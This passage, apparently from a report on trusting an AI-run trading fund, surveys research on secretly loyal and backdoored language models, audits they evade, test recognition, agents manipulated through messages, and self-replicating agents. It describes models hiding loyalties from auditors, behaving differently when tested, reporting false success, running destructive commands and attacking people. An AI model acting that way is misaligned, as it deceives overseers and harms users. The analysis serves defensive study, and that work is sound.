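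The members also couldn't measure how well the removal had worked, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. They could plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the same treatment and check whether the backdoor still worked. If it did, they would know not to rely on the treatment. Otherwise, they would have evidence that the treatment works on backdoors like theirs, but the company's could be of another kind. Replacing the model with one the company had never touched would avoid this uncertainty, if the members trusted whoever had trained the replacement.

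## Audits of models secretly loyal to someone

Most of the detectors in those experiments look for a trigger or the behaviour it sets off, but a developer could plant an influence that needs no trigger. Suppose the company trains the fund's model to favour the company whenever a trade allows it and the members are unlikely to notice, then gives up the wallet key, the update rights and the server. The company never has to log in or put a phrase in the news, because the model can detect the opportunities on its own.

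*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and others, 2026) calls the actor who benefits from a secret loyalty the principal.

A secret loyalty has to be deliberate, but intent can be hard to establish. Kwon and colleagues give an example in their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, but an auditor would have seen the same behaviour either way. If the fund's agent favoured the company's token, the members might not be able to tell whether the company had planned it.

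### Broad and narrow loyalties

A developer who installs an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what the model will do. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a developer can instill a secret loyalty by supplying only a goal, leaving the model to work out what would serve that goal in each situation.

Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how broad a range of situations activates them and how broad a range of actions the model may take. In the examples below, an assistant is loyal to a fictional tea company, Alder.

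| | One fixed action | Any action that helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Activated by a fixed signal** | When a user mentions "a wet Thursday", the assistant recommends Alder's green tea | The same phrase makes the assistant look for any way to help Alder, such as adding tea to a recipe |
| **Activated by the model's own judgement** | Whenever a user seems likely to buy tea, the assistant adds the same sentence about Alder's green tea | The assistant looks for ways to help Alder in every conversation, and does nothing if the user seems to be a journalist |

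The top-left example is an ordinary backdoor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes something like the bottom-right one, a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time and needs no password. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but Kwon and colleagues, in their summary, treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds.

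### An audit of three loyal models

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect models secretly loyal to a particular politician. They fine-tuned open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage harmful acts on the politician's behalf when a user already held extreme views, and to act like ordinary assistants in other conversations.

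In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet them, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. On everyday requests, the models' wording was almost the same as the originals'.

The auditors had black-box access and one of five levels of knowledge. At each level they used prepared prompts for five techniques: asking the model directly, writing the first words of a confession for it to finish, doing the same in a supposedly private notepad, removing the usual chat format, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. This produced 150 responses per model at each level, and Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent detection by hand.

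| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

There were no detections in 150 responses, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2% on the true rate for these prompts. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful single technique was asking directly, which worked on the 7-billion-parameter model 17% of the time.

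A detection rate of a few per cent could still be useful, since an auditor can ask hundreds of times. But true confessions are hard to recognise, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives. Across the study, an AI judge flagged 106 responses, of which only 71 were correct. Lamerton and Roger could discard the other 35 because they knew which loyalty they had planted, but the fund's members would not know which loyalty to look for.

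Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. They ran it 20 times for each model and level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels. At the fifth, it appeared in 40% to 50% of the audits, depending on the model's size. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its audits before any loyalty training, compared with 40% afterwards. An auditor relying on that test would have accused the wrong model, possibly because a model without loyalty training may go along with an extreme request whoever benefits from it.

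Comparing possible principals gives better evidence. When auditors used the prepared prompts and knew everything, the 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of responses, and apparent loyalty to four others in 4% to 8%. The fund could compare different beneficiaries and market conditions in the same way. Ten beneficiaries and thirty conditions would make 300 combinations, which would require 6,000 audits at 20 per combination. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the fund could expect about 15 false alarms.

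The members already suspect the company, so they start out knowing more than most of these auditors did. But the company could have trained the model to favour a token it owns through somebody else, and the members would then be testing for the wrong beneficiary.

The study tested only small chat models from an older generation, not agents that trade. The models' loyalties were all narrow, and the study used no white-box methods.

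The loyalties were also unreliable. In three further models, loyalty conversations made up only 3% to 12.5% of the training data. The loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of Lamerton and Roger's own test conversations, but in only 3 of 60 Petri audits, even though Petri was given the politician's identity and the conditions. The auditors may have failed partly because the loyalty rarely appeared in unfamiliar conversations. Such a loyalty would often fail in real use too, though Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable.

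### Audits of training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of three datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each one was.

| Share of loyalty conversations in the dataset | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, loyalty conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
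| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In the last sample, about three conversations would have been loyalty examples, so the monitor probably gave one in three of them the highest rating. It also gave that rating to two of the roughly 97 innocent ones. At the same rate, a million innocent conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that an auditor with a large dataset should look for a pattern among the flagged conversations, such as a politician's name that recurs.

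The loyalty conversations were also easy for the monitor to detect because they contained openly harmful advice. A thousand examples of an agent choosing the company's token for plausible reasons would look like ordinary trading.

Some influences may not be visible in the training texts. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and others (2026), who removed every explicit reference to the United Kingdom from a set of training texts. Models trained on those texts still became more favourable to the country, even after an AI judge that knew exactly how the method worked had screened the texts. Reading the training data could therefore expose a loyalty that a company hid carelessly, but finding nothing wouldn't rule one out.

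### Audits with access to the weights

In 2025, Marks and others introduced auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams, with different kinds of access, try to discover it. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders, which require access to the model's weights, could recover hidden objectives, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. In their summary, Kwon and colleagues instead describe the success of direct questioning as mixed.

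Later work has covered other kinds of secret. Cywinski, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model replied as if it knew the user was female, but denied knowing this when asked. The team judged black-box and white-box techniques by whether the evidence they produced helped an AI auditor guess the secret. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

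By late 2026, developers were using automated auditors on their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes agents that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This is closer to what the fund needs than a game with a planted secret, but nobody can measure how much the auditors missed because the total number of faults is unknown.

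The most direct white-box test of loyalty comes from a small software project, *LoyalLens*. It compares a loyal model with a control whose training differed by only about 120 tokens of answers, and its probe separates the two perfectly, even on unrelated prompts. The fund's members would have no such control, because they wouldn't know which tokens had created the loyalty. The probe also has to be trained separately for each principal, so one trained to detect loyalty to the company could miss loyalty to the company's biggest investor.

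A model's internal activity is hard to interpret because a model can know a lot about someone without being loyal to them. If the company trained the fund's model, the model will have learned plenty about the company. In their summary, Kwon and colleagues propose checking whether the model gives one actor's interests more weight than those of similar actors when choosing what to do. The comparison with a clean model in the previous section could show where to look, by revealing that the agent processes reports about certain tokens unusually. That method has been tried only on backdoors, though, and a broad loyalty might affect so many topics that none stood out.

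### Models that recognise tests

A broad loyalty should be easier to detect from behaviour than a rare trigger, because it affects many decisions. The members could repeatedly offer the agent two tokens with identical market data, one of them the company's. An unbiased agent would choose the company's token half the time. If a loyal agent chose it 55% of the time, the number of tests needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, at the usual 5% significance level, would be about

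(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780.

At six seconds a decision, this would take less than an hour and a half.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose instead that a loyal agent recognised 96% of the members' tests and chose fairly in all of those. It would then pick the company's token in only 50.2% of tests overall. Detecting that would require

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.002² = 490,000

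tests, which would take over a month at the same speed.

That case is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it is in a test without changing what it does, and two price reports offer fewer clues to a test than an elaborate scenario. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a technical report from AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

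Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognising a test affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

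Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with roughly similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed what the test was about succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, and so had a reason to disregard the warning, succeeded 23% of the time. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

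This is reassuring about honest models that misunderstand a test, but not about secretly loyal ones, which would have a reason to behave well when tested. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the conditions for activating the loyalty included signs that the conversation was real and that the user wasn't a researcher. Lamerton and Roger didn't measure how much requiring these signs contributed to the auditors' failure.

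Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. If the fund's agent favoured the company in a test, the members shouldn't excuse it on the grounds that the agent thought the test wasn't real.

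Redwood Research suggests deciding how far to trust an audit by measuring how well the model can evade one, including how well it can notice tests and control what its written reasoning reveals. A simple model that couldn't recognise a test would be easier for the fund to audit, though it might trade less well.

### How serious the threat is

Auditors can list the plausible principals, which is the best reason for optimism. The fund's members can name the company, its owners and its main investors, whereas nobody can list every possible trigger phrase. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* also argues that a loyal model has to keep evaluating whether to act, which may leave traces in its internal activity even when it does nothing.

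The same essay expects a loyalty to need more training data than a simple backdoor, which would give auditors more to find. Lamerton and Roger's results support this. They could plant a fixed-trigger backdoor with fewer than 900 examples, whereas their main loyalty dataset contained about 60,000 conversations, including contrasting examples in which the model refused. A reader objected that models already know the well-known organisations and what they want, so a short instruction or a little fine-tuning should be enough. The author accepted part of this but still thought a lasting goal was harder to instil than a fixed response. The disagreement matters less in the fund's case, because the company controls the whole fine-tuning dataset and can include as many examples as it likes. The extra data helps the auditors only if the company shows it to them.

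The threat may be overstated. Kwon and colleagues' example from a deployed model is Grok 4, where the behaviour was reportedly accidental. Researchers built the deliberately loyal models, and the loyalty often failed outside familiar conversations. Nobody has shown that a developer can give a model a broad loyalty that survives changes of prompt, memory and task while staying hidden from auditors who have the weights. A company that wanted to rob the fund might find an ordinary backdoor simpler and more reliable.

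Even a loyalty of limited capability could harm the fund, though. Kwon and colleagues write in their summary that good monitoring could restrict a loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. That would reassure a government worried about a coup, but buying slightly too much of one token is such an action, and it could enrich the company for years. The monitor could also be compromised. In the same summary, they cite research by Bowers and others (2026) in which 32 training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. The coordinator should therefore get its monitoring software from someone unconnected with the company.

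### What access a coordinator would need

Black-box access isn't enough, since auditors who had only that seldom found the loyalty, even when they knew whom the model secretly served. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that evaluators need deeper access because models can recognise tests. The coordinator would have to ask the company for this access.

| Access | What it makes possible |
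|---|---|
| A private copy of the weights | Testing without the company seeing the prompts, and examining the model's internal activity |
| The model that the company started from | Comparing the two and training controls |
| All the fine-tuning data, and any program that scored the model's attempts | Searching for recurring beneficiaries, and retraining without suspicious examples |
| Records of real requests and replies | Building tests that resemble ordinary trading days |
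| A list of everyone connected with the company who could gain from the fund's trades | Choosing which loyalties to test for |

The data would be of little use without a verified record that the weights were trained on it, because the company could hand over a cleaner dataset. The members would have to trust the company to list every beneficiary, so they might want a contract that penalised omissions. The coordinator would need the same access after every retraining.

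The coordinator could also use these materials to test the auditors, by planting a loyalty to an invented token in a copy of the model and seeing whether they found it. It could test a method of removing backdoors in much the same way.

The real requests would make tests harder, but not impossible, to recognise. OpenAI found that models can recognise even simulations based on genuine conversations when the simulated tools reply inconsistently. The fund could reduce this problem by replaying complete market data from past days and changing only the names of the tokens.

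If the fund's agent uses Claude, the company can't supply most of this, because only Anthropic has the weights and training data. Anthropic is unlikely to give them to a fund with forty members, so the members would have to rely on Anthropic's own audits and on Anthropic having little reason to care which tokens they buy. If the agent uses an open model that the company fine-tuned, and the company refuses access, the coordinator could discard the company's version and fine-tune the original model. The members would lose whatever the company had taught the model about trading and have to trust the coordinator not to add a loyalty of its own.

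## What deployed agents and other remotely updated machines show

Promoters of several publicly operating agents have claimed that the agents were independent, often pointing to a wallet as proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates two meanings of autonomy that such claims confuse. In AI, the word usually means that a model can plan and act without step-by-step direction, which many agents can do. In blockchains, it means that nobody can interfere with a program while it runs, so an agent is not autonomous in this sense if an administrator can shut down its server. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, but it lets an agent pay for things without asking a person each time, which the survey calls automation.

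### Truth Terminal and its operator

Andy Ayrey, a researcher, made Truth Terminal by fine-tuning an open Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. The bot began posting on X in June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 of bitcoin to a wallet the bot had named in a post. In October traders created a token called GOAT in response to the bot's posts, and the bot endorsed it. Ayrey had said that neither he nor the bot created the token, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, but the story spread that an AI had launched a token worth $225 million.

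In late 2024 Ayrey had all five powers over the bot. Protos reported that he modified its code and could terminate it at any moment, and anyone who can change an agent's code can also read its prompts and give it orders. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that he could also impersonate the bot, because both of them had the X password and the wallet's private key. Ayrey said in a post, quoted in IQ.wiki's *truth terminal*, that the wallet was "managed by me" and would pass to a trust or similar legal entity.

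The accounts of who wrote the posts seem to conflict but can all be true, because a person can let the model write every word and still decide which words to publish. IQ.wiki reports that Ayrey insists the bot wrote its tweets without his intervention. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* says that he approved the posts and decided whom the bot interacted with. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches of the model's output and steers it towards novelty. The fund's company would gain the same influence by rerunning the agent and releasing only the run it liked.

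Outsiders learned about Ayrey's role mainly because he told them. Nous Research calls the general difficulty of telling whether a person is behind a bot the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. Routine chores offered other clues. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reports that when the bot supposedly registered a website for GOAT, a person had to help with the two-factor login and later fix a fault with the address. Ayrey also said that he lost access to his own X account on 28 October 2024, after which a hacker used it to promote a scam that attracted $400,000. Some people doubted him, but they had no independent record of who controlled the account.

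The closest real case to the hypothetical fund is ai16z, which advertised itself in 2024 as a venture fund "fully managed" by an AI version of Marc Andreessen. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that a person known as Shaw had created and owned it, and that people made the trades for every fund on the same platform. The fund's assets peaked at around $96 million and fell to $37 million within about a day. Protos attributes the fall to investors realising that most of the assets were a token Shaw had made. The platform had been careful never to claim that AI agents owned or controlled any of the money. Whoever had the wallet's private key controlled the fund, and investors couldn't learn who that was from the advertising.

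### Agents that people impersonated

The evidence that developers have impersonated their own agents for money is weak. Grigor and colleagues present this as fact, but their source is a 2024 post on X alleging that a developer had written messages attributed to an agent called raiba ai. They also mention allegations that other developers manipulated agents' outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments, again citing only posts on X. The allegations might be true, but posts on X aren't enough to establish them.

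Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides firmer evidence that impersonation was possible. Its database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz found that people could post as agents with a simple web request, and that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. After a first repair stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive records, they could still rewrite existing posts, so an agent could appear to have said something that neither it nor its owner had written.

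Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of the activity people had directed. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook. An agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post will usually break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

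CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

If an agent's posts come 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart, the average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 11, 1 and 3.5 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.05. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of the 9,838 agents that had posted often enough to classify, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six topics that had made headlines, such as agents founding a religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

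Li used a 44-hour shutdown of the site to check the method. When the site returned, a person had to log each agent in again, so agents with attentive operators should have come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% is well below the 54.8% given above, so those two figures evidently describe different groups, but 87.7% is far higher than either.

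Other evidence did not support the classification. Agents with irregular timing were no more likely to post promotional material, and their owners' X profiles looked no different. Li concludes that timing and content capture separate kinds of human involvement. One of them may instead be a poor measure of human involvement. An owner who gives an agent a legitimate task at an odd hour also makes its timing irregular, without impersonating anyone.

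The method also depends on operators not trying to hide. If the fund's agent traded once an hour, the company could send its secret orders on the hour, and the CoV would be close to zero. Regular timing is poor evidence of independence once the company knows the members are checking it.

Outsiders can also struggle to tell how much a person influenced a single act by an agent. In early 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting software Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment". The operator ran the agent on a virtual machine, without an enclave as far as the report indicates, and switched it between several AI models. This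 setup would give the operator all five powers.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains how the agent could have written the article without an order. OpenClaw describes the agent's personality in a file that both the person and the agent can edit. The agent might have started with harmless instructions and come to treat the rejection as an attack on its identity. The published article could look the same whether or not someone ordered it. A log of who changed the file would help distinguish the two cases, but only if the operator couldn't alter the log.

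### Freysa's claim of sovereignty

Outsiders could check much more about Freysa, an agent launched in November 2024. In *Freysa*, a favourable article from early 2025, onchainlu says that not even the agent's creators can manipulate its core operations, because an enclave on Amazon's cloud creates its keys and signs its transactions. But the article also describes several powers that people kept.

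Freysa runs in fixed periods called epochs, during which the agent is supposed to have exclusive control. As an epoch ends, committee members propose and publish code changes. If enough members approve, a new enclave starts with the changed code. The old enclave checks the new one's attestation and passes on the agent's memory, but the new enclave generates its own keys. This has an advantage over dstack, which gives an approved update the old wallet key. Someone who copied Freysa's key during one epoch couldn't use it in the next, provided the agent moved its money to the new wallet.

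The committee can therefore alter the agent, and it can use an update to acquire the other four powers. onchainlu doesn't say how many members there are, how many must approve an update or who chose them. If the creators controlled enough seats, they could regain control at the next epoch. The people who paid for the agent's access to outside services could also stop much of its work by not paying. Amazon could stop the agent too, and its enclaves don't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access to the machine.

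An outsider could check these arrangements by reading the published code, comparing it with the attestation and finding out who sat on the committee. Truth Terminal's followers had no comparable evidence. Calling Freysa "sovereign" still goes too far, because a group of people could replace its code.

### Who controls execution on agent platforms

These cases are fairly typical of platforms for building "autonomous" agents. Grigor and colleagues compared seven such platforms at the end of 2025.

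| Platform | Control over execution |
|---|---|
| GAME, FetchAI, SingularityNET and Cainam Ventures | The operator controls it |
| ElizaOS | Users must normally trust the host, but developers have experimented with Phala's enclaves and authenticated web sessions |
| 0G | Several machines must agree on the model's answer; at an early stage |
| Olas | Operators control it, with an optional step in which they must agree |

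None of the seven platforms fully removed the host's control. Even the partial protections were often experimental or optional, so an agent built on ElizaOS or Olas might have none of them. Grigor and colleagues were promoting their own framework, VET, and gave each platform only a few words, so their comparison can't replace an audit. It does suggest that the fund's members should ask how their own agent runs and ignore the platform's advertising. A company could truthfully say that its agent used a platform with enclave support and still run the agent on an ordinary server.

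### Directing an agent by talking to it

Even after the members have done all this and the company no longer has any password, key or vote, it can still send the agent messages, as anyone can. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

The study used six OpenClaw agents, four running the open model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, an email account and access to a Discord server. Each also had an owner with administrative control. The other researchers had no formal authority over the agents.

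In one case, a person with no credentials persuaded an agent to damage something that belonged to the agent's owner. Shapira asked Ash, a colleague's agent, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed. Shapira then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. She approved, and confirmed when Ash asked. Ash then disabled its own email client and reported success without properly checking that the secret was gone.

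Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases involving deployed agents and counted at least ten significant security breaches. Some agents disclosed sensitive information to people who weren't their owners, and others ran destructive commands. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they hadn't. An agent could also change its own operating instructions during a conversation, so a request that led it to do this might affect its behavior long afterwards.

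The study shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and didn't count attempts systematically. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk directly to an agent. A carefully configured agent would probably do better. The fund's agent can't avoid strangers altogether, though, because it has a public social-media account and has to read the news.

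Freysa's creators tested the same weakness with real money. They invited the public to trick the agent into handing over a prize pool, and paid out more than $103,000 over five rounds. According to onchainlu, the challenges exposed ways of manipulating the agent through its prompts. The enclave protected the agent's private key throughout, but that protection didn't help if a persuasive message could get the agent to use the key.

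The company would be unusually good at manipulating the agent through messages, because it wrote the agent's original prompts and could practise on its own copy. The coordinator can reduce the danger by having the code treat messages from strangers as information and never as instructions, but the model may sometimes follow them anyway. Limits outside the model, such as a wallet that can pay only approved exchanges, are more dependable, though a deceived agent could still make a bad trade.

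### When the model disappears

Most of these powers belonged to people who had built or hosted an agent, but a government can also stop an agent it has never heard of. Suppose the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the version of Claude that the fund's agent uses, and Anthropic could restore it only 19 days later.

If the agent made a decision every hour, it would miss 456 decisions in that time. The agent would stop even if the members had verified every attestation and removed the company completely. They would easily discover the channel because the model would stop answering, but no coordinator can revoke a government's power over a supplier.

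A coordinator can approve a second model in advance in case the first becomes unavailable. But VeriTrade's identity document names one exact version of Claude, so under VET, replacing it would create a different agent. The document would have to name both models and specify when the agent may switch. The code must also prevent the company from triggering the switch. Otherwise, the company could, for example, block the connection to the first model to push the agent onto whichever model was easier to influence. Running an open model on the fund's own machines would avoid dependence on Anthropic, but the members would depend more heavily on whoever supplied and hosted the GPUs.

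### A bus with a mobile connection

Buyers of other machines face a similar problem when the manufacturer keeps remote access. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses, one made by the Chinese company Yutong and one by the Dutch company VDL. It tested them inside a mountain to block outside radio signals.

Ruter reported that Yutong could access its bus directly to update software and diagnose faults. Yutong could also access the system controlling the battery and power supply through a mobile connection, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates remotely. Ruter's finding did not show that Yutong had ever misused its access.

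In the terms used for agents, Yutong had the power to alter the bus and to stop it. Ruter could look for the channel physically, because a radio connection needs a modem, an antenna and usually a SIM card. Engineers can find these parts, block the signal and watch what changes. Cutting the connection would remove the access, but it would also prevent the manufacturer from repairing software remotely. The fund would face the same drawback if it froze its agent's code. The test directly covered only two buses, but a software update can't add a modem to a bus that lacks one.

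The fund could do something similar by recording every connection its agent's enclave makes and blocking any that the approved code doesn't need. This might expose a forgotten dashboard or a program that sends the agent's notes to the company. It wouldn't expose a backdoor in the model, because the trigger would arrive through the news service, which the fund needs. Cutting the agent off from all outside data wouldn't expose the backdoor either, because the agent would never see the trigger and would behave normally.

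### Tokens with a hidden owner

Blockchain tokens are a closer comparison because their creators often promise to give up control. A token is usually a smart contract, and many of these store the address of an owner with special powers, such as creating new tokens or blocking sales. To renounce ownership, the creator replaces that address with one that nobody controls, and anyone can look up the change on the blockchain.

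A creator who renounces ownership of a token contract can still keep control through other parts of its code. Suppose the contract stores an address labelled "fee receiver", and one line of code lets that address create unlimited tokens. The creator renounces ownership, and a buyer who checks the owner's address finds that nobody controls it. The creator then uses the fee receiver address to create a billion tokens and sells them, making everyone else's nearly worthless. Another version of the trick leaves a function in the contract that can restore the old owner.

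Investigators can search for such powers fairly thoroughly because the contract is ordinary code and anyone can obtain the exact version that is running. Software can list each place where the contract treats one address differently from others. Investigators can then make a private copy of the blockchain, act as that address and see what it can do. If the contract passes requests to a second contract that somebody can replace, they have to search that one too, and a clean result may hold only until someone replaces it.

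The fund's members should search the contract that lists their agent's approved versions in this way. If the company announced that it had frozen the contract by giving it to an address nobody controls, they would still need to confirm that no other address could approve new code. A competent reviewer could probably do this in a few days, since such contracts are short. The same reviewer would have nothing comparable to look for in the agent's model, which has billions of weights and no line that names the company.

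## Whether developers should give up control, and to whom

A token creator who gives up every power over a token can no longer fix its bugs, and an AI agent is likely to need more fixing than a token. The company is both the party most able to rob the fund's members through the agent and the party best able to repair the agent. Whether the company should give up control depends on whether theft by the company or a fault it can no longer repair is the greater danger, and on who would take over.

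### Why builders want to lock themselves out

Nous Research compares an agent whose developer still has the passwords to a puppet. The developer may promise not to interfere, but outsiders can't verify that while it has the passwords. This is a problem for honest developers too. Suppose the fund's agent buys a token, the price triples, and it emerges that the company's director owned some. If the company still had the wallet key, it couldn't prove that it had stayed out of the decision. Had it given up all control, people could suspect it only of something it might have planted in the model beforehand.

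In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people who had experience deploying agents on blockchains and in enclaves, and analysed ten recorded talks. They found that trust was the main motive. One interviewee said that people trust such an agent with money because it has the private keys, so no human can suddenly sell everything. Another valued continuity, since an agent can keep carrying out a policy while people come and go.

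The interviewees were mostly builders, so the study is better evidence of why builders like these agents than of whether users should trust them. One developer said that AIs wouldn't trick people as humans do. That was too optimistic, since OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in the previous model, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Hu and colleagues describe ai16z as fully managed by an agent, although people made its trades.

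They also note that "trustless" technology often moves trust to code, hardware or a governing group. If the company gave up control, the fund's members would have to trust a chip manufacturer, some code reviewers and a committee instead. That would be an improvement if those parties had less to gain from cheating than the company does, and if the members could check more of their actions.

### Protection from the developer

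Another argument for removing control applies even if everyone trusts the company today. Somebody could later buy the company, hack it or threaten its staff. An agent that obeys its developer perfectly will obey whoever controls the developer next, and the more capable the agent, the more that person gains. If the company has already given up control of the agent, a future owner can't acquire that control by taking over the company.

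Locking everyone out protects the members only against later abuse. If the company has already trained a secret loyalty into the model, the lockout makes that loyalty permanent. Someone therefore needs the power to replace the model.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents own assets, make agreements and build a reputation without a human sponsor. It argues that people can't manually oversee millions of agents. This is probably true, but it is a reason to automate oversight, which a sponsor could do. A company with 100,000 employees can't watch each of them either, but it is still responsible for what they do at work.

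### An AI with interests of its own

Some people would limit a developer's control for the AI's sake. If an AI has experiences and preferences, a developer who can erase, retrain and copy it has power over someone, and profits from using that power. Even a modest chance that an AI has interests might justify protections that impose little burden.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* finds no conclusive evidence that today's models are self-conscious. Nous Research's announcement describes AIs as genuine subjects with a right to refuse requests, but it also calls the bot a pet rock, so it's hard to tell how seriously the bot's creators meant the claim about AIs.

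Even if the fund's agent had interests, locking the company out would do little for it. The agent would still have to make a decision every hour, and if the members had frozen its code, nobody could improve its situation. It would need someone with a duty to act on its behalf. That person couldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it wanted, because the company's training might have shaped the answer.

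### The danger of an agent nobody can correct

The best evidence for keeping some control comes from faults that developers found only after a model was in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model. If OpenAI had already given up its power to stop and change the model, the failures would have continued.

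*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers where a complete loss of control could lead. Its authors, Qu, Zhao and colleagues, describe four levels of independence:

1. A human sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by cutting off its accounts.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs, including the model, servers and failed attempts. Its host can still shut it down.
3. The agent copies itself to new machines faster than anyone removes the copies.
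4. The agent also changes its own strategies and code when platforms try to block it.

The third level matters most for stopping an agent. If each copy made another every ten days on average, and authorities removed 8% of the copies each day, the number would grow by about 2% a day and double in five weeks. At the fourth level, the developer can launch the agent and walk away. Qu and colleagues warn that such an agent might turn to fraud or spam because it pays better, even if nobody designed it to. They think good alignment would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out.

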